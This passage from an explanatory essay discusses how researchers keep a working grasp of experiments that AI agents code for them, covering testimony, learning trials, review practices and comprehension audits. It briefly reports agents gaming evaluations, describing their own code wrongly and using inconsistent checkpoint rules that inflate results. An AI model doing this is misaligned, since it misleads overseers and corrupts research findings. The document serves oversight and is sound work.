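The term also has an older and broader meaning. *Don't Outsource the Learning* (Osmani, 2026) reports that MIT researchers used it in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study of people writing essays, to describe how saving mental effort now weakens critical thinking later. In that study, 83% of those who wrote with a language model couldn't quote a line of what they had just written. The MIT meaning concerns a person's abilities, so it is closer to Ben's problem than to Chen's. The 83% figure is evidence of something more like Chen's problem, though, because it measures how well people knew one essay, not how well they could write.

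Neither Willison nor Osmani thinks that people must understand all their code. Willison doesn't mind if he hasn't read a function that fetches data and prints it, since trying it out shows whether it works, and Osmani would happily delegate a script he will never look at again. Osmani's rule is risky in research, where a script may run only once and still produce the number in the paper. Whether a mistake would show is a better guide than whether anyone will look at the script again. A researcher will notice the wrong colours in a plot, but nobody will notice if `load_image` replaces 5% of the pictures with zeros and the accuracy drops slightly.

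### Testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI

Some people at the companies that delegate most to AI have described losing track of their own work. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* quotes an unnamed employee who mentions days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand, and who adds, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He said he barely looked at raw code any more, and that his colleagues increasingly relied on models "even to perceive the world".

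Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote both statements in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, along with one from the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon. He wrote that people have no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first one produced, and that they were still reading the code themselves about one model generation earlier.

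The three describe different things. The Anthropic employee has lost track of particular projects and notices when they break, as Naur would predict. Selsam writes about ability and will, so he includes people who could still check the work but no longer do. If Bainbridge is right, their ability will decline too if they go on like that. Selsam's remark about perceiving the world is perhaps the most worrying. If the agent that wrote `load_image` also writes the summary of the run, the researcher may read that the network can't learn this dataset and never see the blank pictures.

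These people have direct knowledge, but there are only three of them, and none says how often this happens or what mistakes came of it. Anthropic chose which remarks to print, and a story about researchers who can't keep up with their models also advertises the models. The remarks don't establish that most researchers at either company no longer understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues report that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown and people now write fewer review comments per line. This fits the testimony, but it could also come from more verbose code, or from automated reviews that leave less for people to comment on.

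### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Using AI can help people learn. In a trial with 211 people that Fan describes, those with access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

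The clearest comparison comes from a trial that varied the help given to about a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version set up to give hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI.

| Help during practice | Change in practice scores | Change in exam scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
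| Hints only | +127% | No detectable loss |

The students were randomly assigned a version, so the kind of help caused the difference in exam scores. This is better evidence than the Trio trial, where people sorted themselves into the six groups. However, the hint version prevented harm without measurably improving exam scores, and the students were learning school mathematics, not supervising software.

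The most relevant trial of people who are already skilled involved practising patent lawyers and lasted three months. Lawyers given AI drafted better documents. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had not, but juniors showed no average gain. More of the juniors who had used AI did either well or badly, which suggests that it sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Researchers who know their field well may similarly learn from an agent's code if they read it, because they can judge it.

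Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who also appeared in elite contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among the elite users who had started in the AI era, a shift towards the AI-like pattern was associated with slightly better results in those contests. But people also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, and the change in habits didn't closely match the release date of any AI tool. So the study suggests, but can't establish, that skilled people can use AI without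 harming their skills.

### Records of use without a measure of ability

Fan has a name for the reason that none of this settles the question for working researchers, the stock–formation gap. "Stock" is the expertise people already have, and "formation" is the growth of new expertise. Companies have records of millions of conversations with AI systems, mostly from skilled people using what they know, which show the task, the style of use and the output. What matters for learning is

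$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

where $K_0$ is what a person can do without AI before a period of use and $K_1$ is what the same person can do without it afterwards. The company records contain neither number. Trials measure both, or at least compare $K_1$ between groups, but on students and novices, in samples of about a thousand at most and usually over short periods. Fan is careful to say that this doesn't show AI eroding skills across the population, only that current measurements couldn't tell if it did.

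The AI companies' figures don't measure understanding either. On Anthropic's index, Claude can "lead" a task only if a person supervises and approves the result, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to understand it. OpenAI counts how often people step in to help its agents, so reading the code and finding the fault counts as one intervention, the same as typing "still broken, try again".

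Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. For researchers, one test wouldn't be enough, because Ben and Chen would both do badly if asked to find a fault in their own delegated project. A second test on a short program that neither has seen would tell them apart, because Chen would find the blank pictures and Ben would not. Telling Ben from Ada would require testing both before they began to delegate, which is no longer possible for researchers who already work this way.

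## Ways to keep a working grasp of delegated experiments

A researcher has a working grasp of an experiment if she knows its code well enough to predict what it will do, explain its results and find its faults unaided. People who write the code themselves pick up much of this knowledge as they go, so someone who delegates the writing has to get it another way.

In the comparison of two learning-rate schedules, an agent reported the best of 20 checkpoints for the new schedule and the last of 20 for the baseline, which produced a spurious gain of 0.9 points. The numerical gradient check, the initial-loss check and the one-batch check don't catch this error, because the program passes all three.

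### Reading back from the result

The researcher can find this fault without reading the whole program. She can start at the reported number and trace it back to the line that produced it, then to the lines that produced that line's inputs. The 93.9% comes from `max(new_accs)` and the 93.0% from `base_accs[-1]`, so she sees both rules within minutes. This works less well for faults far from the result. The function that loads a blank picture when it can't read a file runs near the start of the program, so she would reach it last, if at all.

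Reading all the code takes time, and the amount is growing. Bodkin and colleagues examined human reviews in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI.

| Code changes | Reviewed by another person, March 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
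| Accounts with 300 or more changes in a quarter | 48% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Much AI use leaves no trace, so the first row includes AI-written code too. The gap in review rates between the first two rows also disappears when projects with more contributors are given more weight. The fall in comments is clearer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers make less effort. They may be writing as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines of code per quarter. At the rates in the first two rows, that code would have drawn about 24 comments a quarter in early 2024 and between 25 and 32 in mid-2026.

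Agents can make reading faster. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, describes a tool he uses every day at the software company Notion. After an agent changes some code, the tool writes a document that explains the background, the idea behind the change, and then the code in a sensible order instead of alphabetically by file. A five-question quiz follows, and Litt doesn't send code to anyone until he can pass it. In the checkpoint example, a quiz about the new schedule could easily leave out the two `print` lines, so the researcher would do better to add a question of her own, such as what the program would report if both schedules were the same.

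### Tests with a known answer

That question has a definite answer, so she can also put it to the program. She takes the checkpoints that the baseline has already saved and passes them in as both methods:

```python
def compare(new_checkpoints, base_checkpoints):
    new_accs  = [test_accuracy(c) for c in new_checkpoints]
    base_accs = [test_accuracy(c) for c in base_checkpoints]
    return max(new_accs) - base_accs[-1]

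print(compare(base_checkpoints, base_checkpoints))    # should be 0
```

A fair program returns exactly 0 because it compares the files with themselves. This one returns 0.9 on average, and it returns 0 only if the last checkpoint is the best, which has a one in 20 chance if the checkpoints vary independently. The test needs no training. Training the baseline a second time would take far more compute and show less, because two fairly scored runs would also differ by more than half a point on average.

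Each test of this kind covers only one part of the program. Another common test is to shuffle the labels of the test images. With ten classes, a sound program should then score about 10%, while one that had trained on the test data would score much higher. But choosing the best of 20 checkpoints would raise the score by about half a point at most, which few people would notice. To expose the blank pictures, the researcher can ask the program to load a file that doesn't exist, which should produce an error. Each test takes minutes to write, but she has to suspect the right part of the program first.

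### A record of the agent's choices

The researcher can also have the agent write down every choice that her request left open. An entry reading "new schedule: best of 20 by test accuracy; baseline: last of 20" would let her spot the fault in seconds. But agents often don't notice that they have made a choice, as Mitsui's experiment showed.

A fixed form avoids some of this, because the agent no longer has to work out what counts as a choice. For every number it reports, the agent could fill in which data and checkpoint the number comes from, how many settings it tried, and which runs or examples it left out. Differences between the two methods are easy to see when their answers are side by side. The form takes a few minutes to read, and it will miss anything it has no field for.

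An agent can also describe its own code wrongly, so a record that runs as a test is safer than the agent's description. Mitsui's decision pins, which store an input with the result the user chose, matched the benchmark's verdict on 96% to 97% of 703 generated programs. A record also remains available after the chat ends. Mitsui points out that a decision made in a chat stays in the chat log, so the next request that raises the same question may get a different answer.

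### Rewriting the core by hand

For most experiments, the part worth rewriting is the scoring code, which turns the network's outputs into the reported number. The researcher has the agent save every checkpoint's predictions to a file. Working from her own plan, not the agent's code, she writes perhaps 20 lines to compute the accuracies. To do this, she has to choose a checkpoint. If she takes the last one for both methods, her gain will be close to 0, and she will find the `max` when she looks for why the agent got 0.9.

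Rewriting the scoring takes about an hour, while rewriting the training program could take days and would mostly repeat what well-tested libraries already do. The rewritten scoring can't reveal faults that occur before the predictions, such as the blank pictures. It also fails if she makes the same mistake as the agent, for example because she thinks reporting the best test score is normal.

Litt describes an option between reading code and rewriting it. Claude had written a script that moved his website to a new framework, and he couldn't judge the script because he didn't know the framework. He asked Claude for an interface in which he could run the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this gave him an understanding similar to doing the work by hand, but much faster. For the checkpoint example, such an interface could show each method's 20 accuracies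 and mark the one that goes in the report.

### Review by a second AI

The simplest review is to ask the agent to check its own work. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested this on 212 real changes to open-source programs. Each had introduced a defect that developers fixed later, typically after about three months. In one case, a program read a Python generator twice, but a generator yields its values only once, so the second read got nothing. The fix took one line, but all eleven models failed the task.

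On average, the models completed 60.7% of the original tasks, but in only 14.8% of cases did they also avoid the later defect. They did worse on silent defects (12.5%) than on loud ones (18.5%). When Claude Opus 5 reviewed and revised its own work, its success rate rose from 24.5% to about 36%, but it also broke some working code, and the share of original tasks it completed fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. In all 212 cases, a person had written the defect and the project had accepted it, so these figures don't show that people are better.

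A reviewer should help more if its blind spots differ from the writer's. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors get past both, compared with 40% if they always miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family miss nearly the same errors, and that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself.

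In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Song, the sole author, discarded one set of Claude reviews because he couldn't confirm that the model had produced them. His results only weakly support using a second model, and even the mixed pair missed over 40% of the errors.

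Evidence on research code is more encouraging. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tests a system in which the auditing model must come from a different company than the model that did the work. Of 25 results that were wrong in the report, results file and log alike, an automatic comparison of the three found none, while the model auditor flagged 23, 21 of them for a sound reason. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three companies all recognized five machine learning runs in which an agent was known to have gamed the evaluation, but five is a small sample and the gaming was fairly obvious.

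Auditors can also report too many problems. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 open-source projects for bugs. The best run cost $1,185 and found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, but it reported 8,285 findings, or about 400 per project. Expert and AI judges considered about 85% of the findings in the study valid, yet the maintainers had fixed few of them. Compared with the maintainers, the models reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, and fewer cases of inputs that a program should handle but doesn't.

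Both lines behind the checkpoint fault correctly compute what they appear to compute. An auditor asked to look for bugs may therefore pass them, or bury the fault among hundreds of harmless findings. Auditors need the logs and code to find such faults, so the researcher should provide them and ask whether the code computes both methods' numbers by the same rule.

The table applies the five practices to this fault and to two from earlier examples. The entries are estimates.

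| Practice | Different checkpoint rules | Blank pictures for 5% of files | Unreadable replies left out of the score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back from the result | Yes | Only if the reader gets to the loading code | Yes | Minutes to days |
| Known-answer tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minutes each, for someone who knows what to test |
| Record of choices | If the form asks | If the form asks | If the form asks | Minutes |
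| Rewriting the scoring | Yes | No | Yes | About an hour |
| Second AI | Probably, if asked about it | Probably | Probably | Little money, but time to sort the findings |

### Comprehension audits

Researchers under pressure can skip all of these practices. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to make understanding a condition for continuing the work. They propose comprehension audits, similar to the oral examination of a thesis. Independent auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a piece of work such as a finished experiment, study its code, results and history, and call a meeting at short notice. In up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.

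The proposal distinguishes three depths of understanding. The questions in the last column apply them to the checkpoint example.

| Depth | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Which checkpoint does each accuracy come from? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | How does the gain compare with the variation between runs? |
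| Limited | Model internals and root causes of model behaviour | Why does the schedule suit this network? (No answer required) |

At least one person at the meeting must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the experiment. Auditors judge what the team understood when it accepted the work, so cramming beforehand shouldn't help.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by someone who has quit, and it sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the company must stop developing the work and releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a bad grade.

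The proposal's appendix illustrates the grading with two invented conversations from such meetings. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fictional composites", generated by the model Claude Fable and then edited, so they are not evidence that audits work. In one, a team has a program that automatically forwards the best-scoring checkpoint. The team lead says the program leaves out runs that stop early, but the code keeps them and fills in their missing scores with the median, so the team fails. In the other, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and reported the second run. She can't justify this, but she knows what she did and what she doesn't know, and her team passes with recommendations.

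By the same standard, a researcher who says that both schedules report their last checkpoint would fail the audit. One who correctly describes the two different rules, and sees the problem when asked, could pass, because the audit tests whether people know their experiment, not whether they have good scientific judgement.

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. Suppose a share $p$ of all pieces of work would fail, and the auditors choose $n$ of them at random. Each one passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one failure is

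$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25%, the chance of at least one failure in 17 audits is $1 - 0.75^{17}$, or 99.2%. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%. Reaching 99% takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 audits at 5%.

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every team that lacks understanding. If they recognized only 70% of these teams, the 25% would fall to 17.5%, and they would need 24 audits instead of 17. A clean record also doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate, since 17 audits would find no failures about one time in 20 even if 16% of the work would fail.

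No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, so the method suits important projects at large companies better than a university group's weekly experiments. They concede that if a trial found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to find the gaps. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also hesitate to fail anyone. A small group could still use the main idea by having members explain their delegated experiments to each other without an assistant.

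### The comparison with compilers

All of this would be wasted effort if agents found and fixed errors better than people do. Hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces. Haldar argues in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that programming has always advanced by adding layers that let people forget the ones below and concentrate on the problem, and that nobody has ever understood the whole stack. On this view, people can likewise stop keeping track of agent-written code.

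When Patel and colleagues told five models about a defect, the models repaired it 91% of the time. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of research-level scientific programming on which the strongest models seemed unable to solve more than about 60% of the smaller problems. Many of the errors were in the benchmark, and after its defects were corrected, twelve models scored between 84% and 98%. Anyone who had trusted the human-made answers over the models' code would often have been wrong.

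The comparison fails for specifications, because compilers and automatic differentiation start from a program that fixes what the result must do, while a request for an experiment leaves choices open. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that, of 57 faulty programs that three families of auditing models all missed, 44 were faulty only in behaviour that the specification didn't settle. Two models classified the faults, so the count is uncertain, but a better auditor couldn't reliably have caught such faults without knowing what the user wanted.

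Haldar accepts that in most cases people can't yet treat agents like compilers. He thinks the present stage is the worst, because agents are good enough to take over the work but not good enough to trust. That leaves people in the monitoring role that Bainbridge warned about. This is a reason to prefer known-answer tests to reading the code, since a test works just as well when the researcher is tired.

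The comparison does hold for parts of an experiment that have a complete specification. If an agent rewrites a data loader to run faster, the new version must return the same images as the old one. A program can check that, so the researcher doesn't need to read the code.

Elsewhere, she needs to know enough to name a possible problem. The five models that repaired 91% of known defects completed about 75% of the original tasks, and they avoided the defect unprompted in only about a quarter of those. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the models find it harder to notice a problem than to repair it. In the checkpoint example, the researcher has to know that the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average and that test data mustn't decide which result to report, but she doesn't have to know how to load a checkpoint. Subject knowledge matters too. Hu and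 colleagues report that 78% of the defects that had lowered the models' scores required specialized physics or mathematics to detect.

### Knowing enough to take the next step

Litt proposes a narrower standard than a working grasp, and he calls it understanding in order to participate. He argues that a project takes many rounds with an agent, and people need a rich set of concepts about the system to come up with the next idea. His argument doesn't depend on agents making errors, since he agrees that they are getting better at checking their own work.

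In the checkpoint example, the next step might be to test whether the gain grows with longer training. If each method trains for 40 passes instead of 20, the program picks the best of 40 checkpoints for the new schedule. The highest of 40 scores averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for 20, so the apparent gain rises from 0.9 to about 1.1 points. A researcher has to know this selection rule to take part in this step. Without it, she would conclude that the schedule helps more in longer runs, and might spend weeks trying to explain why.

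Litt gives no measurements, and he sells software for this kind of collaboration. Someone could also meet his standard without a working grasp of an experiment, because it allows people to take part with an agent's help and ignore code that doesn't affect their next steps. A researcher could plan five more experiments sensibly without reading `load_image`, and run all of them on training data in which one picture in 20 is blank.
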